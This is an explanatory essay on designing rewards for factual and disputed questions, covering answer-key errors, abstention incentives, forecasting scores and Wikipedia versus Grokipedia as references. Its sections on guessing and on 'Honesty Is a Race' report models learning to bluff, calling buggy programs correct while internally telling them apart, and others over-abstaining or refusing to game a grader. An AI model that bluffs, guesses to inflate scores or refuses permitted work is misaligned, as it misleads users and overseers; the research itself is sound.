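| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
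| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 |

Most of these cuts were made for reasons other than wrong answers. For example, the original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. But the researchers removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) when they checked for ambiguity and conflicting sources, far more than OpenAI's estimate of 3%.

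The way they chose questions probably explains part of the difference. In the earlier steps, they had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which also selects questions with wrong answer keys, as with DeepSeek's search questions.

The revision also reduced false rejects. The original grader had marked a model wrong for answering that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, because the key listed 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Answers for small counts must still be exact. Adding such ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

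Keys written by experts can be worse. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that specialists write and vet. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Some corrections changed the wording of the problem, so 42% is not the share of wrong answers. OpenAI had a second person answer questions independently, which is quick for a date of birth but would take far longer here, because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours.

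### Why models learn to guess

Training with an accurate answer key can still teach a model to make things up. Many checkers give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where a student should never leave a blank. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

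A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing gets an average reward of about 0.003, while abstaining gets 0. Suppose a model answers such a question eight times, with one lucky guess, four wrong dates and three abstentions. Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets a large positive advantage, and the other seven responses get the same negative advantage. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong date, and abstaining never gets a positive advantage under this reward.

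Some ignorance is unavoidable in language models. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after that training. They want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention, because adding a few tests for made-up answers won't outweigh those benchmarks' influence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench among the well-known benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

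The choice of score can reverse a ranking of models. The table gives results on SimpleQA Verified for four models from 2025, in percent. The last column subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | −19.7 |
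| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 2.9 |

GPT-4.1 gave twice as many right answers as Claude Opus 4, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. SimpleQA's official score combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. It still favours GPT-4.1, by 39.9 to 28.3. If a model gets c answers right in A attempts at N questions, this score is

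F = 2c ÷ (N + A)

Attempting one more question raises the expected score if the chance of answering correctly exceeds c ÷ (N + A), half the current score. GPT-4.1 would therefore raise its expected score by guessing whenever its answer has more than about a 20% chance of being right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the score encourages guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead.

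### When to answer

Suppose that a right answer pays r, abstention pays b and a wrong answer pays nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering pays on average

p × r + (1 − p) × 0 = pr

The model should answer when pr, the expected reward for answering, is greater than b, the reward for abstaining. If p = 0.7 and r = 1, the expected reward for answering is 0.7, so the model should answer if abstaining earns a reward of 0.5 and abstain if it earns 0.8. If abstaining earns nothing, the model should answer however unsure it is.

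The same rule covers penalties for wrong answers, because adding the same amount to every reward changes neither the best choice nor the advantages. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, adding λ gives 1 + λ, λ and 0. The model should then answer when p is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. For a model that is 70% sure, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33.

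Under the all-or-nothing reward based on web pages, b equals r, so only the drift penalty favours answering.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a three-level reward that gives 0 for abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a two-level reward that gives −1 for both. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-level reward is the same for both, so neither has an advantage. With the three-level reward, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

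The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over four sets of factual questions, which the model answered with retrieved documents to read. The researchers had trained it on questions from one of the four sets.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

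The three-level reward cut wrong answers by about two-thirds, but the two-level reward produced more right ones. Without documents, both models in the study gave slightly fewer right answers after training with the three-level reward than before it. The researchers' main measure is right answers minus wrong ones. The three-level reward trains models to maximize that same quantity, so its lead on the measure is unsurprising.

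Better evidence comes from where the model abstained. On one benchmark's hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time. On GSM8K's school math problems, which it was not trained on, it abstained only 2.7% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. Under the rule, the model should answer only if its chance of being correct is above 25% when the reward is −0.5, 50% when it is 0 and 75% when it is 0.5. On the benchmark used for training, the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions respectively, so abstention rose with the reward, as the rule predicts.

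### When the unchecked claim is a bluff

In these examples, the safe choice was to admit ignorance, but a reward can also make a false claim the safe choice. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. The program should return the fifth term of the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, but a bug makes it return 7. The model can report the bug and name the input that triggers it, and the checker can run the program on that input to confirm it. If the model says the program is correct, tests can't prove it, because they can miss bugs. A model that is rewarded for answering "correct" without proof will therefore also be rewarded for that answer when the tests miss a bug.

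In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied such rewards in three settings. The model earns b for one verdict without a check, and r for the other if the checker accepts the evidence. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeds in a share p of its attempts at the checked verdict.

| Setting | Pays b, unchecked | Pays r, if the check succeeds | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | "The goal follows from the rules" | "It doesn't follow", with a list of everything that does | 0.77 or 0.66 |
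| Code | "The program is correct" | "It has a bug", with an input that reveals it | 0.735 or 0.708 |
| School mathematics | "I don't know" | A number that matches the key | 0.701 |

In the first two settings, the researchers deliberately left the first verdict unchecked. When a program has a bug, a model that falsely answers "correct" always earns a reward of b, while a model that looks for the bug earns pr on average. Honesty therefore earns more on average when pr/b is greater than 1. At p = 0.7, r must be more than 1.43 times b.

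The tasks were controlled and the models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and most results near the threshold come from one or a few runs. The researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. They calculated that dividing by it would lower the threshold for one of the puzzle models to about 0.77.

Across seven combinations of task and model, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, while most runs well below 1 did. For puzzles and code, the researchers define collapse as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time when it is true. One of the code models soon stopped reporting bugs altogether when pr/b was 0.95, but still reported 74% of them after 100 steps when it was 2.

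The evidence between those two ratios is weaker. At 1.25, both code models first fell almost to zero and had recovered only to 39% and 49% when training ended. The training set also contained correct programs, and early training on these pushed the models towards judging buggy programs correct too.

For school mathematics, the rule puts the break-even penalty for a wrong answer at 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. With four times that penalty, about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Under the rule, a model should answer those problems. But the rule assumes that the model can estimate its chance of being right on each question, and here abstention spread from one problem to another. A penalty of 9 may therefore be reasonable for scoring a finished model but far too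 harsh for training one.

### How a run below the threshold can recover

The success rate p can change during training. On the easier logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov set b to 0.6 and r to 0.737, so pr/b started at 0.95. An honest attempt initially earned an average reward of 0.57, slightly less than the 0.6 for bluffing, and honest verdicts became rarer. But the checker rewarded only attempts with valid evidence, so the remaining attempts improved. Their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86 by the end, which raised the average reward for an attempt to about 0.64. In all four runs, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% and then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

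To test whether the checker caused the recovery, the researchers replaced it with a lottery that gave a reward of r for an honest verdict 77% of the time, whether or not the evidence was valid. The average reward was initially the same as with the checker, but better evidence no longer increased it. All four lottery runs collapsed.

The "race" in the paper's title is between attempts improving and bluffs crowding them out. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs with the checker recovered, and at 0.80 none did. On harder puzzles at 0.92, none of three runs recovered fully within 160 steps. But they ended at 20% to 47% honest, while three lottery runs ended near zero.

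The models that collapsed on the easier puzzles could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart internally. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. It still ranked the two kinds correctly in 92% to 99% of pairs, even though the models now called nearly all the puzzles derivable. The researchers therefore call the behaviour bluffing.

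### Paying too much for the checked verdict

If a low reward for finding bugs leads to bluffing, a developer might set the reward very high. The table shows the results for the two code models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, after 100 steps. The test had equal numbers of buggy and correct programs.

| pr/b | Qwen: bugs reported | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: bugs reported | Phi: correct programs called correct |
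|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models found more bugs but labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy. Overall accuracy fell from 73% to 69% for Qwen and stayed at about 70% for Phi.

A false report of a bug earns nothing, but every update that made the models more likely to answer "buggy" on a buggy program also made them more likely to say it on correct ones. When r is high enough, this effect outweighs the reward of b for calling a correct program correct. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements before training that this would happen above a ratio of about 2.2, which is consistent with the results at 2 and 3. When they trained the Qwen model only on buggy programs, it called every correct program buggy after 30 steps, even at a ratio of 1.25.

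A developer can instead start with a generous reward and reduce it once the model's attempts have improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on the harder puzzles. They first rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, and then switched to the rewards that had failed when used from the start. The model ended 78% to 82% honest in three runs, compared with 20% to 47% without the first stage.

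## What a reward can still check when a question is ambiguous or disputed

The question "What is the longest river in the world?" has no single answer to put in an answer key, because the answer depends on how people measure rivers. The usual figures put the Nile first, but some measurements put the Amazon first because they start from a different headstream or end at a different point on the coast.

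Suppose the answer key is "Nile" and a model answers eight times. Five answers are only "the Nile". The other three name the Nile but explain why the Amazon is longer by some measurements, and the grader fails them for not committing to one answer. Under GRPO, each short answer gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each careful one −1.29, so training gradually removes the better answers. A more lenient grader could pass all eight, but every advantage would then be zero and the reward would not train the model to be more careful.

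Answer keys such as SimpleQA leave out questions that have no single answer. People still ask these questions, and a developer who wants to train on them has to check something other than a match with one correct answer. The right check depends on why the question has no single answer.

| Why there is no single answer | Example | What a single reference gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The question is unclear | When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | It rejects right answers to other readings, such as the date of the premiere |
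| The evidence conflicts | Does fasting help people with diabetes? | It picks one side and rewards the model for ignoring the other |
| The definition is disputed | What is the longest river in the world? | It hides the choice of definition that decides the answer |
| People's values differ | Should the state pay for everyone's healthcare? | It treats the key writer's opinion as a fact |
| The event hasn't happened yet | Will the central bank cut interest rates in March? | It doesn't exist yet, and once it does, it can't tell a lucky guess from a good forecast |

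Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, tested whether models adapt to differences of this kind. They collected 458 questions, each with Google results, and experts labelled how the results disagreed. The experts asked whether one person could accept all the answers. One person could for "Who has the biggest airport?", because King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia covers the most land and Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers. A good response gives both facts without presenting them as a debate. When nobody could accept all the answers, as with research for and against fasting, a good response reports the disagreement and takes no side.

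Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) responded properly to 83.3% of the questions with compatible answers but only 36.2% of those with conflicting opinions or findings. The second figure rose to 87.9% when the researchers told the model what kind of conflict to expect. The model therefore seems able to handle these questions but often doesn't without that information, which makes this behaviour a reasonable target for training. But no model in the study identified the kind of conflict correctly more than 65.3% of the time. A training program that used even the best of them to choose the reward rule would apply the wrong rule to about a third of the questions.

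### Several accepted answers

The simplest way to handle an ambiguous question is to include every plausible answer in the answer key. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) does this for a set of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, about half of which were ambiguous. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and rewrote the question to fit each one. For example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out has two answers, 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for the release in cinemas. The full task requires the rewritten questions as well as the answers, so a model can't get full marks by listing only the dates.

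Nobody can be sure that such a key is complete. Min and colleagues used one worker and no reviewer for the training questions, and 47% of those questions had several answers. That was lower than the 51% on a comparable set with two workers and a reviewer, probably because one person working alone misses some readings. Keys can also become unwieldy. *ASQA* (2022), a later dataset based on AmbigQA, reports up to 46 readings for one question. A developer could weight the readings by plausibility, as Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) suggests for scoring vague claims by public figures.

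Writing these keys by hand is slow, so *A2Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) automated the work. Five search models answered each of 49,938 existing questions 16 times. After filtering, four language models examined the evidence for answers that differed from the key, and the researchers accepted an alternative if at least three found it supported. People agreed with 96% of a sample of 100 accepted answers. The process added alternatives to 19% of the questions.

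The researchers then trained models with GRPO. A response in the right format earns 0.1 if none of its answers is in the key. Otherwise it earns

reward = 1 − 0.4 × (1 − F1)

where F1 again combines precision and recall. If the key lists the Nile and the Amazon, naming both earns 1 and naming one earns 0.87. Naming both and adding the Yangtze earns 0.92, so a wrong extra answer costs less than a missing right one.

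This leniency also encourages hedging on settled questions. Suppose a question has one right answer and the model has narrowed it down to two candidates. Listing both earns 0.87. Naming one earns 1 if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, so naming one earns more on average only if the model assigns that answer a probability above 85%.

Even so, the longer keys seem to help. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged an F1 of 48.4 (out of 100) on four sets of multi-step questions, and 48.1 on AmbigQA. A model trained on the same questions with only the original answers scored 44.4 and 44.6. The model trained on the longer keys gave 1.51 answers per question on average, so it didn't list candidates indiscriminately. Unlike the full AmbigQA task, this reward doesn't check whether the model explains which reading each answer fits, so "Nile, Amazon" earns full marks without an explanation.

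### Conflicting sources and accurate attribution

When sources contradict each other, a good answer points out the contradiction as well as listing the answers, because they can't all be right. For example, a Wikipedia article once gave the number of monks who know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse as both two and three.

Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, wrote 253 questions about contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. They gave five 2024 models both passages for each question and judged the answers to 48 of the questions by hand. The best model, Llama-3-70B, reported the conflict properly for five (10.4%), and for 21 (43.8%) when the prompt warned it about contradictions. Even with the warning, it did so for only 17.6% of the questions where the contradiction was implicit, as when one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania* and the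 other gives only the number aboard and the number who died. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repetition can still sway a model that has already seen evidence on both sides, though less than a model that has seen none.

A checker can grade whether a model correctly reports what a source claims, even if the checker doesn't know which source is right. For example, it may be unsettled whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile, but the checker can still read a given survey and confirm whether it puts the Amazon first.

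Zhao, Hao and colleagues made a reward from this idea in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026). They first examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant that had all passed a check of the final answer. In 85 of them, the sources cited as separate support came from the same origin, and another 32 overlooked a conflict. A reward for the final answer alone would have scored these the same as well-supported answers.

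Zhao and colleagues' checker applies a series of tests and stops at the first failure. A later failure gets a higher reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward alone and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge its answers to 512 questions before and after training.

| First failure | Reward | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant source for a main claim | 0 | 186 | 20 |
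| Only one supporting source | 0.17 | 42 | 4 |
| Sources share one origin | 0.33 | 123 | 172 |
| Overlooks a conflict | 0.50 | 63 | 110 |
| Overstates or understates agreement, or doesn't say which sources disagree | 0.67 | 53 | 123 |
| Weighs conflicting sources badly | 0.83 | 20 | 33 |
| None | 1 | 25 | 50 |

The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale from 1 (the first row) to 7 (the last). Much of the gain came from basic citation. Of the answers that reached the test for overlooked conflicts, 39% failed it before training and 35% afterwards, so training improved the model's citation of sources much more than its detection of conflicts between them.

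The reward measures how well an answer uses its sources, not whether it is true, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If independent sources all make the same mistake, an answer that repeats it can pass every test. Checking only attribution would be even weaker, because an answer can quote one side accurately and ignore the other. In the experiments by Cattan and colleagues, the cited sources supported 96.2% of Gemini's factual sentences, yet the model rarely handled conflicting opinions properly. Rewarding every mention of disagreement would encourage too much hedging, which models already do on some questions whose sources agree.

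### Matched prompts for political questions

Accurate attribution can show what each side believes, but not which values should prevail. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) warns that training models towards a single "average" user may flatten differences between people's views. A reward could instead check whether a model treats opposing views equally.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described such a test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It gives a model two prompts that ask for the same work from opposite political positions. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens US healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens it. Another language model then compares the depth, engagement and quality of the two responses, without having to decide whether the law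 works. Anthropic uses the same idea of even-handedness in training Claude.

A test that only compares responses can give two equally bad essays the same score as two good ones. A model trained on that test alone could earn full reward by refusing both requests, which is one reason to measure refusals separately, as Anthropic does. Scores can also depend on the grader. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts that a Claude model had graded, and the two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

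Someone also has to decide which pairs deserve equal treatment. Arguments for and against a healthcare law plausibly do, but equally persuasive essays for and against the safety of the measles vaccine would mislead readers. Anthropic concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead rewards a single answer for covering many distinct perspectives. Small models trained this way did better than larger models that were only instructed to cover many perspectives. This reward also depends on someone's judgment about which perspectives belong in the answer.

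### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, leaves part of that judgment to its users. They write notes that correct or add context to posts, other users rate the notes, and X displays a note only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how this differs from counting votes. Suppose 90% of left-leaning raters and 30% of right-leaning raters approve of one note, while 65% of each group approve of another. If four in five raters lean left, the first note has an overall approval of 78% and wins a simple vote. The bridging calculation models each group's approval as

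approval = helpfulness + viewpoint × slant

with viewpoint +1 for the left and −1 for the right. The first note has a helpfulness of 0.60 and a slant of 0.30. The second has a helpfulness of 0.65 and no slant, so it ranks higher.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using this helpfulness value to train a model that writes notes. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, and the training program would calculate the reward from those predictions. The paper calls this reinforcement learning from community feedback and presents it as a research agenda. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citation counts, which measure popularity rather than agreement between people with opposing views.

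Language models can already write notes that do well under such ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field study on X, found that raters across the political spectrum judged AI-written notes more favourably than human-written ones. Among centrist raters, the advantage was about 10 percentage points. The AI-written notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The study compares notes by people and models, so it doesn't show what training on the ratings would achieve.

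Agreement between the two sides doesn't make an answer true, however. Most people on both sides may have learned at school that the Nile is the longest river, and they might rate the flat answer as more helpful than the careful one. A true statement that one side dislikes would earn little reward. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) also points out that a few very active users can make estimates of helpfulness unstable.

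### Forecasts that events later settle

A question about the future has no answer key yet, but the developer can ask the model for a probability and calculate the reward once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so training uses the negative of the score as the reward.

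Suppose an interest-rate cut has a 70% chance of happening.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that the Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that honest forecasts get the best score on average, which gives forecasters a reason to state what they really believe. A reward of 1 for predicting the right outcome and 0 for the wrong one lacks this property. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a model that says "yes" receives 0.7 on average whether it claims to be 70% or 100% sure. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such a reward will make models overconfident.

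The Brier score can also make a model guess too rarely when it has to name an outcome as well as a probability. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained on the Brier score alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of samples. The score gave little reward for a correct guess made with low confidence. Adding a point for a correct answer reduced this to about 4% and improved accuracy, while the Brier score on validation questions stayed the same. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't reward overstating it.

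*FutureWorld* (2026) reports that agents trained on live questions made better forecasts over consecutive days of training. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%, but long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

GRPO's rescaling may contribute to this drift. Suppose the model gives forecasts of 60% and 80% for the interest-rate cut. If the cut happens, the rewards are −0.16 and −0.04. If it doesn't, they are −0.36 and −0.64. Relative to the average of the two rewards, the 80% forecast scores 0.06 higher if the cut happens and 0.14 lower if it doesn't. If the true chance of a cut is 70%, these differences cancel out on average, since 0.7 × 0.06 equals 0.3 × 0.14. But GRPO divides them by the standard deviation, which turns them into +1 and −1. The 80% forecast then has an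 average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favours it even though both forecasts are 10 percentage points from the true chance. *AlphaBet* (2026), which also trains forecasting agents on the Brier score, includes an experiment on how GRPO normalizes rewards.

Outcomes also arrive slowly, and each one provides little information, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes. Events given a 70% chance should fail to happen about 30% of the time, so only a large set of forecasts can show whether a model is well calibrated. Outcomes can settle only questions about events. A developer could ask whether the next major river survey will rank the Amazon first, but the result would show what the surveyors measured and leave open which definition is best.

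### Whether training on checkable questions carries over

These rewards take extra work, which may be unnecessary if training on checkable questions also improves answers to disputed ones. Some researchers expect it to, because habits such as comparing evidence and looking for mistakes are useful for both. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) cites several studies in which better reasoning helped with tasks that don't seem to require it.

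The opposing argument, which follows from the river example, is that a model rewarded only for single, definite answers may learn to give them even when the evidence doesn't justify them. It may also neglect qualities the checker doesn't test, such as a fair account of the other side.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to open-ended conversation, where answers vary in quality but there is no answer key. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems scored by a rule-based checker, and another on ordinary conversation prompts scored by a reward model that predicts human preferences. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test conversation, with a language model as the judge.

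| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

These results partly support each side. Training on mathematics greatly improved conversation, but far less than training on conversation did. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still fell short of conversation training, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of the gain from mathematics may have come from learning to give a usable answer.

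The evidence is less favourable to transfer when the task is to predict disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well models predict the variation in annotators' labels. Across 60 experimental setups and three tasks, RLVR-style reasoning made these predictions worse, while prompting models trained on human feedback to reason step by step made them better. This fits the worry about false certainty, but the study compares ways of reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

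Neither study trained a model on checkable questions and then tested it on disputed ones, and such experiments appear to be rare. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a study of how models respond to noisy evidence, reviews research on conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt says. It reports that none of that research compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning. An experiment could train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with ordinary answer keys and one with keys that also accept careful answers, and then test both on the conflicting search results that Cattan and colleagues collected.

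## Who curates the reference, with Wikipedia and Grokipedia as the case

A developer who uses an encyclopedia as ground truth also adopts the judgment of whoever decides what goes into it. Volunteers make those decisions for Wikipedia, while a language model writes the articles in Grokipedia, a rival launched in October 2025. A developer could switch from one to the other by changing little more than a file name, and training would then reward different answers to some questions.

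### How Wikipedia's editors decide what to state

Wikipedia has three core content policies. Under the first, verifiability, any statement that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge needs a citation to a reliable source that directly supports it. Editors may remove a statement that lacks one. The second forbids original research, so editors can't publish their own findings. The third requires a neutral point of view, which means representing all the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion.

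All three policies depend on which sources count as reliable. Editors argue about this in public and record their verdicts on the most disputed outlets in the Perennial Sources list. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) describes this list, which rates 880 web domains from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Low ratings discourage citations but don't always prevent them.

Verifiability on Wikipedia depends on whether a claim has been published. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiability, and truth* says the policy once set its threshold as "verifiability, not truth", and argues that articles must also fit the known facts.

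Suppose a historian finds a register showing that the architect Lúcio Costa was born in 1901, not 1902. Until a reliable source publishes the discovery, Wikipedia's editors should keep 1902, and a model that correctly answers 1901 will lose reward. Such cases are rare, because reliable publishers get most dates right, so a reward based on Wikipedia usually favours true answers. But the reward measures agreement with what editors had accepted from approved sources on the day someone copied the encyclopedia, which can differ from the truth when the sources are wrong, late or one-sided. Wikipedia also contradicts itself on some facts.

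### How Grok writes and corrects Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk promoted it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, after objecting to Wikipedia's use of outlets such as The New York Times and NPR. The company's language model, Grok, writes or adapts the articles and chooses their citations.

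Readers can't edit Grokipedia articles directly, but they can suggest changes, which Grok approves or rejects. In the first months, Grok decided on half of all suggestions within about three minutes, according to DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026). Grok also suggests changes, and by February 2026 it was the main source of the suggestions it reviewed, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

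DiResta and Robertson examined 225,496 suggestions to Grokipedia and found that decisions on them had stopped around 24 April 2026. SpaceX went public on 12 June, and readers' requests to add this were still pending when the two researchers published in August. A training run that used Grokipedia as its reference that summer could have marked a model wrong for correctly stating that SpaceX was public. Updates resumed in September, and ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reported a new version at the end of the month.

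The record of past corrections is also unreliable, so a developer could not use it to find out why Grokipedia supports a claim. After a mass rewrite on 14 March, the site began to show many accepted suggestions as rejected because the passages they referred to had changed. In several cases the article still contained the correction.

### What comparisons of the two find

Much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis copied nearly all of Grokipedia in its first week and found that 56% of articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were also copies. The entry on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles and found that they fell into two groups,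 with about a third highly similar and the rest substantially different.

The two encyclopedias also differ in their sources. The table shows how Triedman and Mantzarlis divided the citations at Grokipedia's launch, using the ratings on Wikipedia's list. Most citations on both sites go to domains outside the table's three groups.

| Rating by Wikipedia's editors | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
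|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Grokipedia's citations included 42 to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Wikipedia had none.

Wikipedia has an obvious advantage when its own editors supply the ratings, so the researchers repeated the comparison with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Higher-quality domains still received a larger share of Wikipedia's citations (27.4%) than of Grokipedia's (21.3%). One of the two researchers works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, though he did this study independently.

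Studies differ on whether Wikipedia or Grokipedia cites academic sources more. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and two among Wikipedia's. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025) found that academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's in 1,000 heavily edited articles, which they collected in September 2026 for a revised version of the paper.

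Their methods probably explain much of the difference. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work, whereas the earlier study classified websites. Wikipedia's editors often cite scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive, and these citations aren't counted as academic when only the website is classified. The articles and dates also differ. The newer figures matter more to a developer because they cover the kind of prominent subject that training questions are often about.

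Slant is harder to measure than sourcing. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate the neutrality of articles on 1,394 politicians from many countries. The models rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 30%. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though by the smallest margin of the four. Grokipedia favoured politicians from parties on the economic right, while Wikipedia slightly favoured those from socially liberal parties.

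The ranking is more convincing than the percentages, because Claude rated only 25% of all the articles neutral while DeepSeek's model rated 87% neutral. The researchers have not yet compared any of the ratings with human judgments.

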